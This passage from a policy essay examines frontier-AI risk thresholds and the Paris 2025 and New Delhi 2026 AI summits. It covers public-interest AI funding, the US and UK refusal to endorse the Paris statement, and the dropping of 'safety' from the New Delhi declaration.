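2. By then the developer has spent a great deal of money and has rivals close behind, so it will be tempted to explain away a worrying test result.
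3. This is harder for a developer that has already published its limit, because outsiders can compare the result with the promise.
4. Testers can measure something that gives warning before the harm happens.
5. Whoever sets the limit will set it low enough to matter.
6. Developers should therefore fix their limits before they know which model will reach them.

People in the debate disagree about measurement, who sets the limit and what "intolerable" means. Few dispute the commercial temptation, which Clifford described to MPs after Bletchley.

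#### Can anyone measure the risk?

Aviation regulators can draw on the failure records of parts that have flown for millions of hours. Frontier AI has little comparable history, and new models keep replacing the ones that people have studied. A deeper difficulty, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), is that the methods used for reactors and aircraft assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper reports no consensus on the best method. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act nevertheless calls on developers to use "state of the art" methods, without defining them.

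The experts in the OECD survey had similar doubts. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), they gave an average rating of 1.23 to the statement that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking. They gave an average of 0.00 to a strict rule against deploying any system above a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust the estimates.

Some participants in the Paris session replied that nuclear power had also been a new industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The comparison has some force, because researchers are now trying to do for AI what the American Reactor Safety Study did in 1975, when it broke a rare catastrophe into smaller events, estimated how likely each was and combined the results. Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber threats proposes using Bayesian networks, maps of linked probabilities that analysts can update as test results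 and reports of real attacks come in, and works through phishing as an example.

Much of the evidence needed to set thresholds is still missing. Anterola and colleagues start their calculation for cyber attacks from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their own inputs, such as success rates, as illustrative. With uncertainty that large, a limit of $500 million in added harm, like the one in the example above, would be almost impossible to apply. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress.

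A risk threshold in dollars or deaths is therefore not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for release decisions. Capability thresholds work better, since testers can at least check whether a model completes a task. But someone still has to explain why that task marks the start of severe danger, which requires at least a rough estimate of risk. Soon after Seoul, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) noted that companies were increasingly defining thresholds by capability, and that it was unclear whether these kept risk at an acceptable level.

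In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept the uncertainty and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. That seems right for biological weapons, where setting the threshold too low delays a product but setting it too high could kill a great many people. The argument does not settle how wide the margin should be, and a company in a hurry to release a product will prefer a narrow one.

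#### Should companies set their own limits?

The experts rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds more firmly than any other of the survey's 98 statements (−1.43). They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They did not want governments to set thresholds alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The questionnaire did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea, so it is better evidence of how the experts want them set than of support for having them.

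Events since Seoul have supported the worry about companies. Anterola and colleagues call the existing thresholds ad hoc and point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had listed cyber attacks in its framework as a possible serious risk but had postponed setting a threshold. In February 2026 it dropped the category, though it continued to test models for cyber-attack abilities. A developer that keeps a strict limit while its rivals have vague limits or none will face pressure to loosen it.

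They propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring, with companies free to be stricter. Outside auditors could use these to compare companies immediately, but enforcing the minimum would require a public body with powers to inspect and punish. At the time of the summit, the British government was in no hurry to make a minimum enforceable. Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

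The Seoul text provided a partial check, since companies were to take input from their home governments, but the governments had no agreed position to offer. Their own pledge to define thresholds could have set a common minimum. Because it failed, the companies' thresholds had no outside standard.

#### How bad is "intolerable"?

The companies did not define "intolerable" in their text, nor did the ministers define "severe" in theirs. Raman and colleagues tried to supply a definition that covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and even "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They wanted to keep spectacular catastrophes from drawing attention away from slower harms such as mass discrimination. Their broad definition gives the kinds of harm that could count, but not how much of any of them would be too much, and they deliberately chose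 not to draw red lines.

Others have been willing to define such thresholds. In March 2024, two months before Seoul, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since put numbers into law, covering risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

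Those figures do not specify how likely such a disaster must be before a developer has to act, and a different legislature might reasonably have chosen 20 deaths or 500. Participants in the Paris session made the general point that setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough?", which is partly a question of values, and that a precise number can hide this. Better measurement will not settle that part of the question. Governments routinely make such choices for aircraft and power stations, and the ministers at Seoul could have proposed a level of harm, even a provisional one, without waiting for the science of AI testing to mature.

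## Paris, 2025: opportunity and public-interest AI

At Seoul, ministers gave themselves until the Paris summit to propose thresholds for severe risk. Within two months, the French organisers had made clear that their summit would instead focus mainly on spreading the benefits of AI, and the means of building it, beyond a handful of large companies.

### An agenda chosen in 2024

President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot to prepare the summit. She was an engineer with a doctorate in AI who had run the mobile-phone industry's global association and had just co-chaired a government commission on AI, which reported in March 2024. On 19 July she explained her plans on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). France was calling the event an "Action" summit, she said, because safety tends to focus on risks and keep people from "being on the front foot", and because after two summits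 the organisers had to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted to take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments without seeking new ones. The main result would be public-interest AI, which she described as helping people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe to get computing power, data and practical training.

Five days later, Pouget wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024) that France had already given misuse and loss of control a lower priority. A 2024 paper from the Council of the European Union lists the five topics that the summit eventually covered.

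Donald Trump's return cannot be the explanation, because he did not win the American election until November 2024. In July of that year, Bouverot had remarked that nobody knew how it would turn out.

Pouget's explanation is partly commercial. By his account, the French commission largely dismissed the catastrophic risks as hype and suggested that they served to justify barriers that would protect the dominant American companies. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, required American providers of computing power to report foreigners who trained powerful models. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier. France also had its own developer to protect, Mistral, and had tried to weaken the rules on powerful models in the EU's AI Act. Pouget warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not just looking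 after its own companies.

Bouverot also disagreed with the British about where the danger lies. She argued on the podcast that chatbots are not critical systems, because if one stops working, the user goes without an answer but no flight is delayed. In her view, risk arises when an industry such as aviation relies on a model, and such industries already have procedures for checking new technology. This is a sensible way to deal with malfunctions, but it does little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to prepare a biological attack, because that person does not have to go through an industry regulator.

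### Five tracks and a co-chair

The organisers divided the work into five tracks, each with its own envoy:

- public-interest AI, to provide shared data, open models and training;
- the future of work, including a network of observatories to measure how AI changes jobs;
- innovation and culture, to speed up adoption by businesses while protecting copyright and paying creators;
- trust in AI, covering safety, security and the manipulation of information;
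- global governance, to coordinate existing initiatives and bring in countries that had no part in them.

More than 700 people sat on the groups that began preparing these tracks in the summer of 2024, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The organisers counted 119 countries that took part in none of the major international AI initiatives and only seven that took part in all of them.

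India's role as co-chair became public in January 2025. Indian officials sat on the steering committee and in all five groups. One of them, Abhishek Singh, led the governance group with the French diplomat Henri Verdier. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations for seven months.

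The event was also far larger than its predecessors. About 150 representatives had come to Bletchley, while the French expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from business and civil society in Paris. They planned a week of events around the two official days, with a scientific conference, a weekend of art, a business day at the start-up campus Station F, and an exercise in which up to 300 AI developers and security experts would rehearse cyber-security crises.

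### What public-interest AI means

Public-interest AI is AI built and used mainly for the common good rather than for profit. Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* describes the track's official aim, which was to build "critical open public infrastructure" for AI around the world. In practice, the French mostly meant shared resources, such as datasets and software tools, that a hospital or a small country could use to build a system without paying for everything itself.

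Three other terms overlap with it:

| Term | What defines it | An example that is not public-interest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | The licence, which lets anyone use, study, change and share it | An openly published model tuned to write scam emails |
| State-owned AI | The owner, a government | A ministry's system for tracking political opponents |
| "AI for good" | The worthy purpose of an application | A flood-warning service that a company can withdraw or reprice at will |

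Public-interest AI does not have to be fully open or state-owned. The press kit allows for "controlled access" to some resources, and medical records are an obvious candidate.

The definition is harder to apply when a for-profit company publishes a model's weights for free and a health ministry adapts the model to answer patients' questions in a local language. The ministry's system fits the definition, but the company's model probably does not, because companies often give models away to win market share. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI's 'public* treats this practice as the main competition for non-profit developers.

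Even if the model works, the company's motive matters, because the ministry can keep its copy but the company decides which languages the next version will cover and whether it will be free. The people who speak the language may have had no say either. Ayah Bdeir, who runs Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, told The Next Web that missionary Bible translations had become training data for some Indigenous languages before their speakers had agreed to anything.

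However, motives are hard to verify and often mixed. Google and Salesforce, for example, are among the foundation's main backers. It is easier to check who controls a system, on what terms others can use it, and whether anyone can take it away. By these criteria, a free commercial model is useful for building public-interest AI but is not itself an example of it.

Bdeir's case for openness rests partly on accountability. In Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, she told Hala Hanna, the host of an MIT podcast, that police and immigration departments already use AI, and asked how anyone could examine its mistakes if it was closed. But nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and users can remove its safeguards. These drawbacks are minor for the modest, specialised models that the French wanted to fund, but possibly very serious for frontier models.

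### The money and the projects

Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025) announced the foundation's launch on 11 February with $400 million. The core partners are the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland joined France as country partners. France contributed €100 million, about a quarter of the total. Bouverot had expected governments to supply half, which would have required the other eight countries together to contribute nearly as much as France.

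Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI and head of the AI Collaborative, told Kahn that the bottleneck was data rather than computing power (*France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation to support public*, 2025). Governments hold much of the data that could help to cure cancer or analyse policy, but the public cannot easily use it. Macron emphasised computing power as well as data, and said the foundation would help France and Europe develop "our own AI ecosystems".

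The foundation has been slow to spend. Bdeir became chief executive only in January 2026. In June the foundation made its first grants, worth $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is less than 1% of the money committed at the launch. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and offline tools that keep Indigenous data within its territory. Bdeir told The Next Web that scale "is not always the measure".

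The foundation has also built products with partners. Suno Sutra, developed with the Indian government's language unit, is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 the foundation launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations had put together in seven weeks. The foundation wants to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but in July 2026 its commitments were still only just above the original $400 million. Bdeir told Hanna that the foundation was "essentially a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once", and acknowledged that this made it complicated to run.

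France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI. Eleven countries, five international organisations and 37 companies, including Nvidia, IBM and the electricity company EDF, supported it. Its main task is to standardise how companies measure AI's environmental impact, which is difficult because many do not disclose how long they train their models or how much energy their chips use. The subject suited the hosts, who warn in the press kit that AI's energy use is on an "untenable trajectory" and also advertise France to data-centre builders as a country where 93% of electricity came from low-carbon sources in 2023.

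Another project, Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), develops free software for detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material. Discord, OpenAI and Roblox backed it, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics initially housed it. This safety work had an immediate use, but it had little to do with the frontier risks on the agenda at Bletchley.

The largest sums came from private investors, who Macron said had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, more than 250 times the funding for Current AI. This included €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a huge data-centre campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. The investors expected a return, so their pledges are not directly comparable with grants. Still, plans to build data centres in France made up much of what was announced at the summit.

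### What the statement covers

The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which is about 750 words long. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI.

The governments name six priorities: making AI accessible; making it open, ethical and safe; encouraging innovation while avoiding "market concentration"; improving work; making AI sustainable; and cooperating on governance. To carry these out, they point to a public-interest AI platform that its founding members had launched, a planned network of observatories on jobs, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. They also reaffirm support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI.

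The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences, about 70 words, near the end of the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The governments first agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Finally, they promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement.

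The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. It also omits the governments' own Seoul pledge on thresholds, the network of AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, which had come out on 29 January. It does not ask the companies for the safety frameworks they had promised.

### Abandonment or correction

One World Trust's *The AI Safety Summit Process* warned before the summit that France might be sidelining safety in favour of economic ambitions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said people concerned about safety thought the French had downgraded it. After the summit, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". RUSI, a British defence think tank, complained more specifically about the lack of follow-up with the Seoul companies.

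Others welcomed the change. An essay published by eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, concedes that the statement was modest but calls the summit a success for moving beyond Bletchley's focus on risk. Pouget had made a similar point before the summit, writing that many countries worry most about missing out on AI's opportunities and may care more about lost jobs or disappearing languages than about rogue systems.

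The preparations partly support the French position. The trust group included more than 20 states, about 50 civil-society organisations and around 30 companies. It planned to work on cyber security and serious risks from malicious use, and to review the companies' commitments. Loss of control was not on the agenda, and Bouverot said shortly before the summit that there was "no evidence of that risk today". Yoshua Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report, thought nobody could still dismiss the risk as science fiction.

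In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published in January 2025 before the summit, Dennis, Ben Clifford and colleagues welcomed the wider agenda because it made room to discuss how countries could share AI's benefits, but warned that it could dilute the work on safety. They wanted updates in Paris on the companies' frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes. The summit's statement alludes to the companies' promises in half a sentence and omits the report and the network. Participants did discuss thresholds at the OECD's session outside Paris, but that was a side event.

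The defenders are right that the agenda needed widening, but this does not excuse the missing follow-up. A week-long event for more than a thousand people had time for a session for sixteen companies to report on their promises. The French government had itself endorsed the Seoul pledge on thresholds, and could at least have explained why no proposal was ready.

Bouverot's best argument was that the world already had enough voluntary commitments. On the podcast in July 2024, she proposed replacing them with technical standards and publishing how well each company met them. That would have been stricter than anything agreed at Seoul, where the companies kept the right to judge themselves. But the Paris statement contains no standard for frontier models and no deadline for writing one.

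## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Paris statement

The Paris statement was non-binding, so endorsing it would have committed the United States and the United Kingdom to very little. Both had endorsed the texts of the two earlier summits, and both would endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later. Neither said at the time exactly which words in the Paris statement it objected to, so any account of their reasons must rely partly on the wording, the timing and officials' remarks.

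### What an endorsement is worth

A government that endorses a non-binding text pleases the host, avoids explaining a refusal, and can cite the text against other governments later. The main risk is that other governments can cite it against the endorser too. Diplomats like to build on wording that governments have already accepted, so a phrase that has no immediate consequences at a summit can reappear in a UN resolution.

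By endorsing the Paris statement, the Trump administration would have renewed a promise made while Joe Biden was president. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. Both ideas came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024.

A government may withhold its endorsement because it dislikes the content or wants to signal something to others, such as an ally or its own voters. It may also be bargaining, though threatening to stay out helps only while the host can still change the text. Its officials may also not have finished their consultations. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, and the Élysée, the French president's office, said that more countries might still join the Paris statement, according to Business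 Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

A country's absence from the Paris list does not show whether its government refused to sign or was just slow. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but none of them is on the Canadian copy of the list. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that several Bletchley countries besides the US and the UK "had refused to sign", but the list alone cannot confirm this.

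### From the drafts to the refusals

According to Worldcrunch, usually only a few passages of the text are still disputed by the time leaders arrive at a summit. EU delegations saw a draft of the Paris statement on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump took office, so his administration had about three weeks to influence a text that was already in draft.

A draft of the statement dated 30 January leaked the week before the summit. The AI news site Transformer published it in *Leaked*, which doubted that the Trump administration would accept a text about "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, told the site that endorsing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if the United States did not sign, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

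The final text matches the leaked draft almost word for word. One sentence on global governance varied between copies. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, the participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the January draft and the published version, they only take note of discussions in international forums. Officials may have changed the sentence and then changed it back, or different versions may have been circulating. Neither version contains much detail about what global governance of AI would involve.

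On 10 February, the first day of the summit, The Times reported that the United States had made it a condition that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, according to RUSI. The next day a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said that discussions were continuing (Reuters, in Teiss' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*). Confirmation that neither country would sign came soon after the American vice-president, JD Vance, took the stage (the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*). Downing Street gave its reasons that afternoon.

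### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, but about "AI opportunity". The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has him making four main points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
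- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- The administration would use AI to make workers more productive, and did not expect it to replace them.

Most of his examples of bad regulation were European. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, had led some small firms to block European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He still asked for "international regulatory regimes", but wanted them to encourage the technology rather than stifle it.

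He also argued that demands for safety rules very often come from companies already ahead in the market, and that politicians should ask who would benefit from such rules. The French commission on AI had voiced a similar suspicion a year earlier. The question is reasonable to ask of a lobbyist, but a company can gain from a rule that is also needed, so the answer does not settle whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

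Vance was less relaxed about security. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and warned that a country that bought technology from authoritarian regimes would be "chaining" itself to a master that wanted to seize its information infrastructure. Most listeners took this to mean China. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, found the promise heartening. In *Emergency blog post*, he called security "in some respects 'the new safety'", a neglected problem on which American politicians of both parties might still agree.

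Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke next. Vance did not stay to hear her, as CSIS noted.

### The American refusal

Washington did not immediately explain its decision, so the case for each explanation rests on anonymous reports and on the text itself.

The most common explanation is that the Americans objected to particular words. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the obstacle was the language about sustainable and inclusive AI. This is plausible because both words are in the statement's title and together appear another ten times in the text, so the French could not have removed them with a light edit. On his first day back in office, Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and begun withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. It would have been awkward for his vice-president to endorse a statement on "inclusive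 and sustainable" AI three weeks later.

The objection looks weaker when the words are read in context. "Inclusive" mostly refers to involving more countries and groups in AI, and the two mentions of "diversity" concern the AI industry and languages. At Seoul, less than nine months earlier, the United States had also endorsed a ministerial statement with "Inclusivity" in its title. But that was under Biden, and the new administration was objecting to words it was removing from its own documents.

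The second explanation is hostility to global bodies. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the "excessive focus on multilateralism" as well as the references to inclusivity and the environment. This also fits the text, which cites UN resolutions, the UN's development goals and UNESCO, as well as the planned dialogue and panel. If the Times report was right, the French text met only one of the three American conditions, since it left out existential risk but kept the environment and the UN. Even that omission may not have been a concession, because the leaked draft had not mentioned existential risk either.

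Opposition to European regulation explains Vance's speech better than it explains the US refusal to endorse the statement, since he could have endorsed it and still given nearly the same speech. According to PYMNTS, a source close to the organisers told reporters that the Americans were expected to abstain because of their resistance to strict regulation. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes the statement as a call for regulation, but the statement does not use that word. Nor does it mention the Digital Services Act or the GDPR, and it lists the EU's work on AI alongside that of the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

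Still, refusing to endorse the statement made Vance's speech more forceful. It was his first foreign address as vice-president, and rejecting a text that China and every EU member state had accepted showed the Europeans that he was serious about doing things on American terms. That probably made refusing more attractive, but the objection to the wording came first, since reporters knew about it the day before he spoke.

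Lack of time is a poor explanation for the US decision. The administration was new, but its reported conditions for endorsing the statement were specific, and France left the list of signatories open after the summit. China's endorsement was probably not decisive either, since the United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

### The British refusal

A Downing Street spokesman said the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The British government specifically objected that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security.

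Both complaints are fair. The governance paragraph recommends dialogue, notes other discussions and calls for avoiding duplication, but does not specify which body should do what. The statement never mentions national security. Its limit to civil uses of AI only partly justifies that omission, because criminals and terrorists can misuse civilian models, a danger the Bletchley Declaration had addressed.

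The complaints do not explain why Britain refused to endorse the statement. The Bletchley Declaration, which the British had drafted, had little practical clarity either. Governments usually find a vague text easier to accept because it commits them to less. Britain could have endorsed the statement and published its reservations, much as Italy had done inside the EU.

Officials' other remarks do not quite match. One person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. A text can be too vague in some places and too restrictive in others, but nobody identified which places. A British government source referred to specific language that the UK had been unable to amend, according to PYMNTS. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted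 removed. The science minister, Lord Vallance, promised to write to her with the "precise details" (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross, wrote to a different peer who had raised the matter, repeating the two complaints from February without identifying any wording (Twycross, 2025).

That reticence encouraged the rival explanation that Britain was following Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported speculation on the day that the UK mainly wanted to side with the United States to encourage further engagement. The timing fits this explanation, because British officials were still negotiating on 11 February and the two refusals became public together.

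The British government repeatedly denied that it had refused to sign because of the US. "This isn't about the US," the Downing Street spokesman said, and Alex Norris, a communities minister, gave Sky News the same answer the next morning, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British* (2025). Starmer's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is harder to believe because The Times had reported the American conditions a day earlier.

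The other agreements the government joined in Paris are better evidence for its case. Britain joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and backed a statement on cyber security. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, later told Parliament that it had also joined an agreement on AI's effects on the workforce (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). A government that was simply copying the Americans would have stayed out of a coalition on sustainable AI. Britain also wanted the Paris statement to say more about security risks, whereas the Americans had reportedly insisted on leaving out the most extreme ones.

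Clark said that the UK had "worked hard" to agree a text but could not accept every part of it, which suggests that negotiations failed. Ministers were still defending the refusal five months later, so a lack of time cannot explain it.

The most likely explanation is that Britain had real objections and that the American refusal made it much easier to act on them. Every other member of the G7 endorsed the statement. If the United States had too, Britain would have been the only member to stay out, over a text it said it mostly agreed with, at a summit in a series it had founded. It seems unlikely that it would have gone that far over a lack of practical clarity. Ritchie and colleagues describe British policy as an attempt to steer between an American focus on growth and a European focus on safety. In Paris the Americans and the Europeans disagreed, so refusing was less risky for Britain than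 it would have been if both had endorsed the statement.

### Reactions and consequences

The French tried to limit the damage. Heise reports that they played down the final declaration's value, although their government had spent months negotiating it. Macron did not give way on the substance and spoke of a "need for rules" and "smart regulation".

British campaigners disagreed about whether the fault lay with the refusal or the statement. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said in a press release that the refusal damaged the country's credibility (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Before the summit, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had told Transformer that the text was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute, an American group with similar concerns, had urged countries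 not to endorse it. Both groups at least partly agreed with the British complaint about security.

The AI firm Anthropic criticized the summit as a whole, not the American and British refusals to endorse its statement. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety issue.

The refusals had no legal effect, and Britain went ahead with the projects it had joined. The political loss was larger because the endorsers had made it a priority to avoid "market concentration" in AI, and most of the leading frontier companies are based in the two countries that stayed out. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, although their complaint was about the lack of tangible results in general.

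Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote the RUSI commentary, instead advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He proposed handling the security risks of the most advanced models through separate channels, starting with the British and American institutes. He argued that any serious agreement needed American support, and that the Americans would accept a narrow text on security more easily than a broad one about society.

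## New Delhi, 2026: impact, access and trusted AI

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. India had moved the focus further from the dangers of frontier AI than France had, and the declaration contained very little that a government could object to.

### What India meant by "impact"

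The summit's motto was "impact". Singh and colleagues explain it as a shift from asking who is building the most capable model to asking how countries can use existing AI to help people whom earlier technology has served badly. Impact here means a measurable benefit to a particular group, such as students who learn more or clinicians who make more accurate diagnoses.

Diffusion is the spread of AI tools and of the computing power, data and skills that people need to use them. It differs from innovation, which is making something new, and from safety, which is preventing harm. For example, building Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use, was innovation, and whether its mistakes could harm a defendant is a question of safety. Its developers are now trying it out in African courts, which is diffusion. Singh and colleagues think it could spread there because the countries share India's common-law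 history and the system needs few resources.

Innovation often fails to lead to diffusion. Singh and colleagues describe promising projects stuck in "pilot purgatory", successful in trials but never used more widely. Diffusion does not make a system safer either. If anything, it makes safety more important, because a fault that does little damage in one courtroom can do far more when a thousand courtrooms use the same system.

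### A summit and a trade fair

The programme had three themes, or "sutras": people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or "chakras", prepared outcomes on skills, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience (mainly AI's demand for energy), science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. During the week, heads of state and technology executives met in a leaders' plenary and a chief executives' round table, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi.

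For the first time, the public could also attend. More than 300 exhibitors filled ten pavilions. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The paper, written by attendees, describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The exact attendance appears to be unknown. Singh and colleagues give approximately 600,000 in-person attendees, and Brookings gives 300,000. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy briefing from DGA Group, reports over 300,000 registered delegates rather than actual attendees. The highest figure may include repeat visits. Even the lowest is about 2,000 times the attendance at Bletchley Park. The number of heads of state or government is less disputed, at just over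 twenty.

Some visitors complained of chaotic entrances and exits, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Galgotias University also caused embarrassment at an event meant to show off Indian technology by presenting a robotic dog made by the Chinese firm Unitree as its own.

### A declaration that takes note

The copy of the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, so one more country had joined since the count of 24 February. The declaration has a short section for each of the seven working groups. Most sections contain a sentence or two on why the subject matters, followed by a mention of something the group produced.

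The verbs are weak. "Take note of" and "we recognize" each occur six times. In diplomatic usage, governments that take note of a document acknowledge that it exists, without necessarily approving of it. "Voluntary" occurs ten times, three of them with "non-binding". For instance, the governments take note of a charter on access to AI "as a voluntary and non-binding framework", and add that it should operate "while respecting national laws".

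"Recognize" is slightly more supportive, but it mostly introduces opinions that few people would dispute, such as that better access to research infrastructure can help scientists use AI. The governments come closest to accepting guidance in the section on energy, where they recognize that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems. The nearest they get to promising action is saying that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, which a government could probably do just by talking to others.

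The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. One working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but its section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

The change matters because the two words usually cover different problems. Security is protection against attackers, such as someone who steals a model or tampers with it. Safety also includes harm without an attacker, such as when a system gives bad medical advice or escapes its developer's control. The governments define neither "secure" nor "trusted". They recognise the importance of a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects", and of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

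AFP read this passage as a cautious treatment of dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens. That is generous, since the declaration names none of those dangers and does not contain the word "risk". It does not refer to frontier AI either, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an American think tank.)

Safety was still discussed during the week. Yoshua Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and several organisations held sessions on testing. DGA Group found that people at side events talked a lot about biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, while political and industry leaders largely left these subjects out of their public discussions.

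### When the wording changed

DGA Group reports that negotiators softened parts of the text "under external pressure", but does not name the source of the pressure. The working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the "Trusted AI Commons". The text also omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech.

Any such bargaining over the text ended well before the summit. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February already has the new name and contains neither "safety" nor "inclusivity". Apart from small corrections and the list of endorsers, the text did not change after that.

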